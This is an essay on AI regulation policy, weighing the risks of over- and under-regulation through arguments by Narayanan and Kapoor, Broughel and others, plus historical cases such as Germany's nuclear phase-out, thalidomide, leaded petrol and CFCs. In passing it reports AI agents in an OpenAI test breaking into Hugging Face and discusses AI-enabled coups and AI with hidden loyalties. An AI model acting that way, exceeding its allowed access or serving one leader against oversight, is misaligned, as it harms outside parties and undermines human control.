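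Tom Davidson and his co-authors made a similar argument in 2025 about AI-enabled coups. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some coups have failed because too many refused. If AI systems can do those jobs and obey a single leader, this protection disappears, even without a world government or a ban. Caplan's two safeguards might disappear too, since no rival could match the leader's power and the AI could keep carrying out his wishes after his death.

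This is a strong reply to anyone who opposes a treaty because they fear tyranny, but it assumes that someone could control a superintelligence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody could, the result would be extinction instead of dictatorship. Someone unsure can reasonably worry about both outcomes, and an effective ban would make both less likely. It would do less to prevent a coup that used existing AI systems.

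The reply also compares a treaty only with an unregulated race, but there are other options. A law could require outside auditors to check AI systems for hidden loyalties, or prevent any executive from directing a company's most capable models alone. Such rules would reduce the risk of a coup without requiring inspectors in every country, but they would not stop a foreign government from building a superintelligence for its own use.

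Bostrom adds that a surveillance system designed carefully in a calm period might keep frightened governments from building a worse one during a crisis. After an AI disaster that killed a million people, few legislators would insist on privacy safeguards. This is a good reason to design the safeguards early, but a weaker reason to build the system early, because a panicked government could remove the safeguards and would then have a working surveillance system.

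## The view that regulatory error is not an existential matter

Some people doubt that a mistake in regulating AI could be existential. They accept that it could waste billions of dollars or kill many people, but they expect governments to notice and correct the mistake, as they do with other technologies. Some also think that talk of existential risk leads legislators to make worse decisions.

### Laws can be changed

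A legislature can amend, postpone or repeal an AI law, and the European Union has already postponed some of its AI rules. Legislators can also prepare for mistakes in advance. In *Rules for Robots* (2023), the economist James Broughel suggests giving any AI licensing law a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless legislators renew it. He wants renewal to be difficult without strong evidence that licensing works.

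The best reply to this view is that no later law can undo an irreversible disaster, so the view is weakest when the error is too little control. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* in November that AI capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continue, but might not. If it does arrive that soon, legislators could miss their only chance to act.

Fast progress weakens the objection less when the error is too much control. It makes each month of a mistaken ban more harmful, but governments can still lift the ban afterwards.

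### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they expect AI to change the world over decades, which would leave time to correct most mistakes. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs. They don't mean that it is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

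"AI as Normal Technology" describes four stages, each with delays. Researchers invent better methods, companies turn these into products, people adopt the products, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around them. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories to benefit from it. Although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

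If AI spreads this slowly, regulators can watch what a rule does and revise it. But slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from deliberate misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend countering misuse through resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments could, for example, screen orders for synthetic DNA and help hospitals and schools find weaknesses in their computer systems. These measures work whether or not the attacker uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer them to nonproliferation, which uses licences, export controls or bans on publishing model weights to limit who can obtain powerful AI.

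Critics of nonproliferation argue that relying on it makes a society more fragile. If everyone uses the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers can study the most advanced models, and people who defend computer networks may lose access to useful tools. A leak or a cheaper training method could then put dangerous capabilities in many hands at once, in a society that had neglected its other defences.

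Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To preserve even that gap, governments would have to keep tightening their restrictions, and might end up with permanent powers over what people can build and publish. Narayanan and Kapoor are open to some restrictions. They regard American export controls on chips as modest, and they think early testing of new models could give defenders time to prepare. They demand a stronger justification when a rule restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal legislative process.

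Narayanan and Kapoor, like 1a3orn, think a regulatory error could make a catastrophe more likely. Unlike people who fear a permanent halt, they worry about what happens when restrictions fail.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own policy could also go badly wrong. They group resilience measures into four categories and expect three of them to help whatever AI becomes. The fourth includes encouraging competition through open models, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can recall model weights once a company has published them. Resilience requires governments to do a lot of ordinary work well. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the United States is bad at this and had taken no concrete federal action by May 2026, even on measures that both camps support. If governments reject restrictions and then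 fail to build the other defences, they will leave AI under-controlled.

### How the argument looks after 2026

The journalist Derek Thompson calls *AI as Normal Technology* one of the best and wisest pieces he has read about AI, but asks what happens if it is wrong. He thinks AI's abilities can surprise even its developers and that this justifies extraordinary government action. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) largely accepts the forecast about jobs but considers jobs the wrong question. It focuses more on whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

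Some evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) compared AI agents released over about two years. Their accuracy had risen dramatically, but their reliability, which includes doing the same task correctly every time, had improved by only five or ten percentage points. In a November talk to historians, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel (2026) said that people were adopting generative AI in the most ordinary way imaginable.

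Other evidence is harder for them to explain. In the same lecture, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great scientists. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that by late November, Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Narayanan expects AI to be best at tasks with checkable answers, and a computer can check a proof. He had also allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. But the Riemann hypothesis is one of the central problems in mathematics, so his assessment now looks too pessimistic.

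*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025, says that impacts will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly. They also claim that the risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack was far from a catastrophe and doesn't refute the argument about slow adoption, but it casts more doubt on the claim about deployment because it harmed an outside company before any product launch.

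They also concede in the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors to themselves. METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly with help from AI, which is a step in that direction. In August 2026, according to *At a glance*, the index to their newsletter, they published early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

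Narayanan doubts that even self-improving AI would transform the world quickly, because many of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. Testing a new medical treatment, for example, often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Such delays are a good reason to expect slow benefits but a weaker reason to expect slow harm, because harmful uses such as attacking a power grid don't require clinical trials.

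The same argument makes some kinds of over-control look less harmful. Narayanan thinks today's models could already transform the economy and that the remaining work is mostly putting them to use. If so, a pause in training new models would do limited damage for years, as long as people could keep using the existing ones. He does not support such a pause, but the case against it is weaker on his account than on Bostrom's.

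### No government rules the whole world

Humanity doesn't lose a technology when one country bans it and others go on developing it. Narayanan and Kapoor think other states can match the best models within months, because the main techniques are widely known. On this view, the United States would lose money and influence if it passed an over-strict law, but the law wouldn't stop AI.

The reply is that governments can make the same mistake together. MIRI's proposed treaty would bind the leading powers and put pressure on everyone else. Governments might also adopt similar policies without a treaty. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor note that many countries turned against nuclear power, which severely limited what it could achieve. Even so, a complete and lasting halt would require agreement among countries that have strong reasons to cheat.

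This objection does not make under-control any safer, because one careless country could endanger all the others. It is relevant to how much difference a single law makes. If a rival would build the same dangerous system six months later, a strict law in one country might only delay the disaster. A law in the country with the leading developers could matter much more, especially if rivals depend on copying their work.

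### How the conditions multiply

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why a permanent, worldwide halt may be unlikely. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a leading government restricts AI far too tightly. Once it has done so, suppose there is a 10% chance that the restriction spreads to every country able to build advanced AI, a 20% chance that governments make it permanent instead of letting it lapse, and a 5% chance that later generations never correct it. All of these have to happen for the error to be existential. If they are independent, the probability is

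0.40 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0004

or one in 2,500.

These events probably aren't independent, because a frightening AI disaster could persuade every government to sign a ban, leave out an expiry date and treat anyone who questions the ban as dangerous. In the table, the overall chances are still 10%, 20% and 5%, but the events occur together more often. From left to right, each percentage is the chance of an event given that the earlier ones have happened.

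| Illustration | Restriction spreads worldwide | It is permanent | Nobody corrects it | Existential over-control error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.04% |
| Correlated | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.72% |
| Strongest possible correlation | 10% | 100% | 50% | 2% |

Moderate correlation makes the probability that all three events happen 18 times as high. The last row is the maximum, because the three events can't all happen more often than the least likely one. With these numbers, the probability can be anywhere from one in 2,500 to one in 50, depending on how strongly the events are correlated, which nobody has measured.

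Adding steps to a calculation like Tokson's can make the risk of under-control look small in the same way. It then matters whether the disaster needs every step and whether one failure makes the next more likely. However, an extinction caused by AI would by its nature be worldwide and permanent, whereas a ban has to spread worldwide and governments then have to keep it in force.

The calculation also leaves out errors that make another disaster more likely. If the same over-strict law drove enough research into secret laboratories to raise the risk of extinction by half a percentage point, a 40% chance of such a law would add 0.2 percentage points to the risk, five times the figure in the table's first row. In Ord's terms, the law would be an existential risk factor but not an existential catastrophe. This indirect danger could matter more in deciding whether to pass the law than the remote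 chance that it lasts forever.

### Ordinary costs, however large

Another objection is that delay does the same kind of harm as any other cautious policy. Broughel gives the example of golden rice, which scientists engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years, and he believes this led to countless deaths in poor countries. If he is right, the loss was terrible, but it didn't threaten humanity's survival or long-term prospects.

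A long delay to superintelligence could cost many lives, but Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" implies that it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe if humanity built the technology later. The strongest reply is that this distinction matters little to someone who cares mainly about people alive today.

Most harms from too little regulation are ordinary in the same sense. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press. They think that if AI is a normal technology, these matter much more than the risk of extinction. The objection applies to both kinds of error, except when a missing rule leads to extinction.

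### Pascal's mugging

Almost any decision could affect humanity's survival through a long enough chain of events. Suppose a compulsory safety test delays an AI model by a week. The model might have helped someone develop a vaccine, which might have stopped a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. Requiring the test would then look like an existential error, but so would not requiring it, since the test might have found a fatal flaw. Calling both choices existential errors doesn't help a legislator decide between them.

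Broughel warns about a related mistake called Pascal's mugging. The name comes from a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. The man is almost certain the stranger is lying, but the stranger can keep raising the promised reward until even a tiny chance of it seems worth more than the wallet. Broughel thinks some people use extinction in this way, to argue that any sacrifice is justified if it makes extinction even slightly less likely. He would ask them to show that the danger exists and that their proposal would reduce it.

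This is a fair answer to arguments from minute probabilities, but a poor one to someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% or 10%, since people buy insurance against much less likely events. Critics have to show that such an estimate is wrong, and they can't do that by pointing to the size of the possible loss. Greaves considers requiring a predictable link, which would rule out most long chains of events, including the one from a week's delay to a lost vaccine.

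Narayanan and Kapoor question the probabilities for a different reason. They argue that the true risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI may be zero, and that research may be able to find out whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore make reducing the uncertainty about AI a policy goal in its own right. That is sensible, but astronomers had years to spare and knew how to measure an orbit, and AI researchers may have neither advantage. Research could also show that the risk is high.

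Broughel prefers resilience as the default and supports this with a table of eight possible situations. He rates resilience as the better choice in four of them and prevention as clearly better in none. But in those four, human-level AI is impossible or harmless, or nobody can achieve the desired outcome anyway. In the other four, including those where an existential danger is real and preventable, he allows either approach. Counting the situations doesn't show how likely each one is.

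He also doesn't entirely dismiss existential risk. He accepts strict rules where a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. He thinks a ban could raise existential risk by giving rogue states or terrorists an advantage, and he counts a global totalitarian regime as an existential threat.

### Who benefits from the word

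Companies and campaigners can both gain from describing a policy dispute as a matter of survival. Microsoft called for a licensing agency in 2023, and Broughel suspects that such proposals may be mainly meant to shut out open-source competitors. He also notes that Elon Musk signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause and then launched his own AI company. Campaigners attract more attention by warning of a threat to humanity than by warning of a threat to privacy.

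The objection applies equally to claims about over-control and under-control, because opponents of regulation can use the same kind of language. A company that wants fewer rules can warn that millions of people will die because of delay or that China will win the AI race. Broughel himself says that hasty regulation could let China overtake the United States, with serious consequences for national security.

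A speaker's interests are a reason to check a claim, but they don't make it false. In Persuasion's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan calls existential threats a valid worry and says he is glad that people study them, although he has built much of his reputation arguing against the most dramatic forecasts. A legislator who distrusts everyone's motives can still ask whether a proposal would be worth adopting if its supporters gained nothing from it. A licence that only the largest companies can afford might fail that test. Incident reports and whistleblower protections would probably pass, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend both regardless of what AI turns out to be.

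## Whether regulatory mistakes get corrected: the record of other technologies

The best available evidence on whether governments will notice and correct their mistakes with AI is how they have handled mistakes with other technologies. That record is mixed. The dangerous sedative thalidomide stayed on sale in West Germany for four years, while leaded petrol was sold somewhere in the world for almost a century. Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations led to a considerable number of deaths and was never reversed.

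### Nuclear power after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. A few months earlier, Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of Germany's reactors into the 2030s, overturning an older plan to close them all by about 2022. After the accident the government went back to the old plan. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors almost at once and the last three in 2023.

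Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017 had kept running. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants, then used it to predict each plant's output with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. They calculated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, based on the extra coal burned, the plants' emission rates and published estimates of the harm from such pollution. They put the total cost at $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from those deaths.

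The size of the effect is uncertain. When Jarvis and colleagues instead used readings from pollution monitors near the plants, their estimated death toll fell by about half. Their published 2022 version put the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, well below their first figure. The preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* estimates 5,800 deaths in total since 2011, while the campaign group WePlanet estimates more than 24,000. Over a dozen years, that is roughly 500 or 2,000 deaths a year.

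The closures also removed the risk of a Fukushima-scale accident in Germany. Jarvis and colleagues calculate that this would have justified a cost of $12 billion a year only if Germany had faced a one-in-three chance of such an accident over 21 years. They cite an estimate of a 50% chance of one worldwide every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its own chance over 21 years would be about 1% at most. Justifying even the lowest cost in the 2022 version would require a chance of nearly one in ten. Germany very likely made a deadly mistake, at least compared with closing its coal plants first.

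Japan had stopped all its nuclear reactors by May 2012, after the Fukushima accident. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) examined whether the resulting rise in electricity prices caused deaths. Power companies had to burn more imported fuel, and household prices rose by 38% in the Tokyo region but by only about 15% in regions that had used little nuclear power. The government regulated these prices, and each region's dependence on nuclear power dated from before the accident, so the regional price differences worked somewhat like an experiment.

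People used less electricity when it cost more, especially in winter, when most Japanese homes use it for heating. Neidell and colleagues then compared deaths in 21 cities at different temperatures and prices, and found that freezing weather killed more people when electricity was expensive. They attribute 320 deaths a year to the price increase, or 1,280 between 2011 and 2014.

Those cities hold 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country reacted the same way, the national total would be over 4,500. The evacuation around the plant led to an estimated 1,232 deaths, and radiation may eventually cause about 130 more. The claim that the halt killed more people than the accident depends on the extrapolation, because the toll in the 21 cities alone is slightly lower than the accident's. The study also doesn't estimate how many accidents the halt may have prevented. Some time to inspect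 the other reactors was surely reasonable after a triple meltdown. Two reactors ran again for about a year from mid-2012, but lasting restarts began only in August 2015.

### Thalidomide, leaded petrol and the ozone layer

In 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative, claiming it was safe enough to take without a prescription. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 children around the world were born with severe malformations, often with very short or missing limbs. That estimate is based on reported cases and excludes miscarriages. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the company he suspected the drug was causing the malformations, and it withdrew thalidomide in West Germany within two weeks. The United States had only a few cases because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve the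 drug without better evidence that it was safe.

Lead in petrol took far longer to correct. American companies began adding it in 1923 to make engines run smoothly. Workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the next year, and in 1925 several scientists warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. The United States began to remove the lead only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. The UN Environment Programme said that year that ending the use of leaded petrol would prevent more than 1.2 million early deaths annually. That figure comes from a model and could be far off, but a tenth of it would still exceed the death toll in any of the other cases.

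Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed very safe when companies introduced them as refrigerants around 1930, because they were neither flammable nor poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs.

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which ozone-destroying chemicals increased by 3% a year. In the simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapses to almost nothing by 2058. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn more than doubles in summer at northern middle latitudes. Two-thirds of the whole ozone layer is gone by 2065 in the simulation,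 according to *Climate Success Story*, Live Science's report on a talk by Newman.

Without the treaty, governments would probably have acted later, once skin cancer rates and crop losses rose, so the simulation probably exaggerates what the treaty achieved. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the ozone layer would have stayed thin long after a late ban. The treaty's success was also uncertain. Richard Stolarski, who co-wrote the study, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the treaty to work as well as it did.

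### Too strict and too lenient at once

Drug regulators can make both errors with the same rule. A company that wants to sell a new drug usually has to show in a trial that patients who take it do better than patients who don't. A useless drug can look effective by chance, and regulators conventionally accept a 2.5% probability of that happening. Statisticians call this a type I error because they start from the assumption that the drug does nothing. Approving a useless drug is under-control, although Kaivanto uses "type I error" for over-control.

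Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, asked what probability would do patients the least harm. An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) sets out the calculation in detail. They assume that a drug is equally likely to work or to be useless with side effects, and choose the trial that minimises

expected harm = ½ [N(αc₁ + βc₂) + n(c₁ + γNc₂)]

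Here N is the number of people with the disease, α is the probability of approving a useless drug, and β is the probability of rejecting one that works. The harm that side effects do to each patient is c₁, and the harm from the disease is c₂, both on a scale from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (death). The second half of the formula covers harm from the trial itself, in which n patients receive the drug and n do not. If the drug is useless, n people suffer its side effects. If it works, everyone with the disease has to wait for the trial to end, and each time n rises by one, the wait adds a fraction γ (0.004%) of the harm that rejecting the drug would do.

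Montazerhodjat and Lo took c₁ and c₂ from a national study of death and disability in the United States, and set c₁ at 0.07 for every drug. Their results for some of the diseases were as follows.

| Disease | Harm to each patient (c₂) | Best probability of approving a useless drug (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
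| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

Pancreatic cancer shows why the differences are so large. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each group. At that size, the usual 2.5% limit on the chance of approving a useless drug would lead regulators to reject about 19% of the drugs that work. Raising the limit to 27.9% would reduce that share to about 1%. On this scale, missing a cure does ten times as much harm as side effects, so the higher limit cuts the harm from wrong decisions by about four-fifths. In the 2019 version, Isakov and colleagues put the limit at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

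Of the 25 diseases in the 2015 version, the usual limit was too strict for 20 and too lenient for five. But those five, which include diabetes, breast cancer and chronic lung disease, affect about three times as many people as the other 20 together. Whether the FDA is too cautious in general therefore depends on whether one counts diseases or patients.

These results are rough estimates, despite the decimal places. Cancer drugs often have worse side effects than the average treatment, and the best limit would be stricter if fewer than half of the drugs that reach a large trial are effective. Regulators also consider much more than one statistical test. Still, one limit is very unlikely to suit both pancreatic cancer and diabetes.

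The FDA has partly corrected for this. Its accelerated approval programme lets companies sell some drugs for serious diseases on early evidence and confirm the benefit later. According to The Cancer Letter, about 12% of accelerated approvals for cancer treatments were withdrawn. Julia Beaver, an FDA official, said some people might think the share should be higher, and that the agency was perhaps being too cautious. The statistical convention has changed less. FDA draft guidance covers Bayesian methods, which let researchers combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. But *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that the first approach the guidance proposes for designing such trials is to calibrate them to the type I error rate.

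### Victims nobody can identify

There is a list of the drugs that the FDA approved and later withdrew, but nobody can list the people who died because a good drug came late or never came. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer (2022) applies this point to AI, arguing that the main losses from precaution are unseen because they are inventions that people never get to make and lessons they never get to learn. An official who approves a harmful product can expect angry families and a public inquiry, while one who blocks a good product will probably hear only from the company.

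Germany fits this account well. Around 900,000 people die there every year, so 1,100 extra deaths are roughly one in 800, and no doctor can tell which patients would have lived if the reactors had stayed open. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) gives this as one reason 81% of Germans still supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Jarvis told Grist that discussion of the policy had focused on prices and carbon emissions, with air pollution "a second order consideration at best".

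The victims of leaded petrol, which was controlled too little, were just as hard to identify as the victims of too much control. Most of those who died had heart disease, and so did millions of people who would have had it without the lead. Doctors noticed the harm from thalidomide quickly because the malformations it caused are otherwise extremely rare. If it had instead made heart attacks slightly more common, it might have stayed on sale for decades. How long a mistake goes unnoticed therefore depends a good deal on how unusual the harm looks, whether the mistake was too much control or too little.

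The harm from over-control can also be harder to measure. Scientists could eventually compare people who had more lead in their blood with people who had less, but they can't study the effects of a drug that nobody developed. Economists could estimate the deaths from the reactor shutdowns in Germany and Japan because the reactors had run for decades, so they knew roughly how much electricity the reactors would have produced. When a rule prevents a technology from ever existing, nobody has such data, so the largest errors of over-control may be missing from any list of cases.

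### What gets a mistake corrected

The time to correction varies greatly, and so does the quality of the estimates.

| Mistake | Estimated harm | Basis of the estimate | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear phase-out | About 1,100 deaths a year | Model of power plants with and without the closures | None |
| Japanese nuclear halt | 1,280 deaths in 21 cities over four years | Electricity prices and deaths in cold weather | Partial, from 2015 |
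| Thalidomide | More than 10,000 children with malformations | Reported cases | Four years after first sale |
| Leaded petrol | Over a million deaths a year, by one estimate | Model | About 50 years from warning to first cuts, 96 to the end |
| CFCs | Two-thirds of the ozone layer by 2065, had use kept growing | Simulation of the atmosphere | 13 years from warning to treaty |

A visible disaster can lead governments to correct a regulatory mistake quickly, but it can also lead them to overcorrect. Fear after the Fukushima accident led Germany to close reactors that were much less dangerous than the coal plants that replaced them.

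Mistakes are also easier to correct when another country has chosen differently. The Americans whom Kelsey protected were evidence that a country could manage without thalidomide. But governments don't always act on such evidence. Germany kept to its nuclear phase-out even though France got most of its electricity from reactors throughout that period. South Korea had also planned to abandon nuclear power, but Deschenes reports that by 2022 it had put those plans on hold because of concerns about energy security.

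Companies with money at stake can delay correction for a long time. The companies that sold leaded petrol paid for much of the early research on whether it was safe. An important reason the United States eventually required petrol stations to offer unleaded fuel was that lead ruins catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, so carmakers needed unleaded fuel too. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, resisted limits for years but supported an international agreement in 1986, when it could hope to sell substitutes.

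Over-control also benefits some companies. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that Germany's nuclear phase-out raised the yearly profits of the country's hard coal plants by 64% and its lignite plants by 17%. The four companies that owned the reactors opposed the policy, but they also owned coal and gas plants, so they recovered some of their losses.

The German case also suggests that repealing a ban may not undo its effects. Parliament could quickly repeal the phase-out, but engineers have been dismantling the reactors and the people who ran them have found other work. Regulating too late can also do lasting damage. The CFCs that companies released before 1987 went on destroying ozone long after the treaty.

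### How far this carries over to AI

None of these mistakes was existential. They killed or injured people, but society kept working, so doctors could notice the victims and legislators could change the rules. The cases are therefore useful evidence about most AI laws, which will cause ordinary harm if they are wrong, but much weaker evidence about an AI system that could kill everyone or a ban that could last for centuries.

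AI may also change faster than governments can correct their mistakes. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning, which is often considered quick. Thirteen years before the end of 2026, nobody had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. At the pace METR found at Anthropic, a 13-year delay would be far too long. But some corrections should be much easier with software. A company can change a chatbot on its own servers overnight, while replacing the world's old refrigerators took decades. The company loses this advantage if it has published the model's weights or can no longer control the model.

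Some errors with AI would probably come to light quickly. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which people noticed at once, is as distinctive as the birth defects caused by thalidomide. Other harms would be hard to trace, as those from lead were. If chatbots made teenagers slightly more depressed or adults slightly worse at reasoning, researchers might argue for decades about whether chatbots were to blame. The deaths that Bostrom expects from delaying superintelligence would be even harder to attribute, because nobody knows which diseases superintelligence would have cured.

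Comparing countries is likely to work better for correcting over-control than under-control. A country that bans AI doctors can see whether patients do better in countries that allow them, unless every country has agreed to the same ban. MIRI's proposed treaty would remove that comparison for superintelligence. Kelsey protected Americans by keeping thalidomide off the US market, but a careful regulator can't protect a country in that way from a virus engineered elsewhere.

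Humanity's survival of all its earlier mistakes is weak evidence that it will survive a mistake in governing AI. If each of 20 powerful technologies had carried a 5% chance of ending civilisation, there would still have been a 36% chance of surviving them all, so a clean record can't rule out a risk of that size. People can also only look back on a history in which humanity survived, however dangerous that history was.

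Luck helped limit the damage to the ozone layer. Companies had based their chemicals on chlorine without knowing that the choice mattered for ozone. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that companies could have used bromine instead, which destroys ozone far more effectively. In that case, he said, the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before anyone was prepared for it.

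Finally, these cases are not a random sample. People collect examples that fit their worry, such as German reactors for over-control and leaded petrol for under-control. They leave out the many times a regulator got it about right, because people don't write studies of disasters that never came close to happening. A longer list would not solve this, so the cases can't show which error is more common or how often governments correct either one. Leaded petrol does qualify Barnett's remark that he can hardly name a technology that society clearly regulates too little. It was one for about 50 years, and it is no longer an example only because governments eventually banned it.

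## How to choose when either error could be catastrophic

Governments have to act before anyone knows which error is more common, so they need a sensible way to make decisions from rough guesses about how likely each disaster is.

### Why the worst case gives no answer

Tokson's rule, to choose the policy with the best worst case, is called maximin. It works well when only one option can end in disaster. For example, a hiker who has a sandwich and finds mushrooms she can't identify should eat the sandwich, and she doesn't need to know how likely the mushrooms are to be poisonous.

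If governments allow superintelligence, it might kill everyone. If they ban it, everyone might die in a pandemic that superintelligence would have stopped, or be killed by a system somebody built in secret. These worst cases are equally bad, so maximin, the rule of picking the option with the least bad worst case, can't decide between them. Comparing their probabilities would break the tie, but maximin treats a one-in-a-million chance of extinction the same as a one-in-two chance. A supporter of a ban might reply that the pandemic scenario is too unlikely to count, and may be right, but that is a judgement about probability, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

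The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar objection to strong forms of the precautionary principle in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. A rule against anything that might cause serious harm forbids both regulation and inaction when both are risky. Sunstein thought people find such rules helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

Weaker forms of the precautionary principle escape this objection. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, so governments can still compare costs. Kaivanto contrasts this with a 1998 statement by 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists, which leaves out costs and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The strictest version would stop an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. Neither a developer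 building superintelligence nor a government imposing a worldwide ban could meet that standard.

People who hold the strong forms often treat one loss as so terrible that no benefit could make up for it. If extinction is infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs any finite loss. But others can make the same claim about losing humanity's future to a permanent ban, and nobody can weigh one infinite loss against another. Kaivanto therefore requires both losses to be finite, however large.

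### Weighing the evidence against the costs

Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a method for making decisions from unreliable evidence. Suppose a regulator gives each new technology a safety test on which harmful technologies tend to score higher. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a given score would be if the technology were harmful than if it were harmless. The regulator should restrict the technology when

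likelihood ratio > [P(harmless) / P(harmful)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The loss from an error is how much worse the outcome is than it would have been under the right decision. For a miss, this is how much worse off society is when the regulator allows a harmful technology than when it restricts it. If a ban would merely move the same dangerous research to another country, allowing the research adds little harm, and the case for the ban is weak even if the danger is enormous. Any harm from the restriction itself makes a false alarm worse and reduces the benefit of a correct restriction.

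Suppose that one technology in ten is harmful. A test gives harmless technologies an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The test's discriminability, which is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation, is therefore 1. This is a poor test, since 31% of harmless technologies score closer to the harmful average than to their own.

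If a miss is 90 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 9 × 1/90, or 0.1. The regulator should then restrict a technology unless the evidence favours harmlessness by at least ten to one, which means restricting about 96% of harmless technologies. If the two errors are equally bad, the right-hand side is 9, and the regulator should restrict a technology only if the evidence favours harm by more than nine to one, which means allowing about 95% of harmful technologies. The table adds an intermediate case and the results for a much better test.

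| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Discriminability | Harmless technologies restricted | Harmful technologies allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 times | 1 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| 9 times | 1 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Equal | 1 | 0.3% | 95.5% |
| 90 times | 3 | 23.2% | 1.2% |
| 9 times | 3 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Equal | 3 | 1.3% | 22.1% |

Using the poor test's results lowers the average harm from errors by only about 1% compared with restricting everything in the first row, or allowing everything in the third. The better test reduces that harm by about two-thirds in both cases. People therefore have reason to want better tests whichever error they think is worse.

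Only the ratio of the harms from the two errors matters. If both errors became a million times worse, the decision would stay the same, so it isn't enough for either side to show that the error it fears would be catastrophic.

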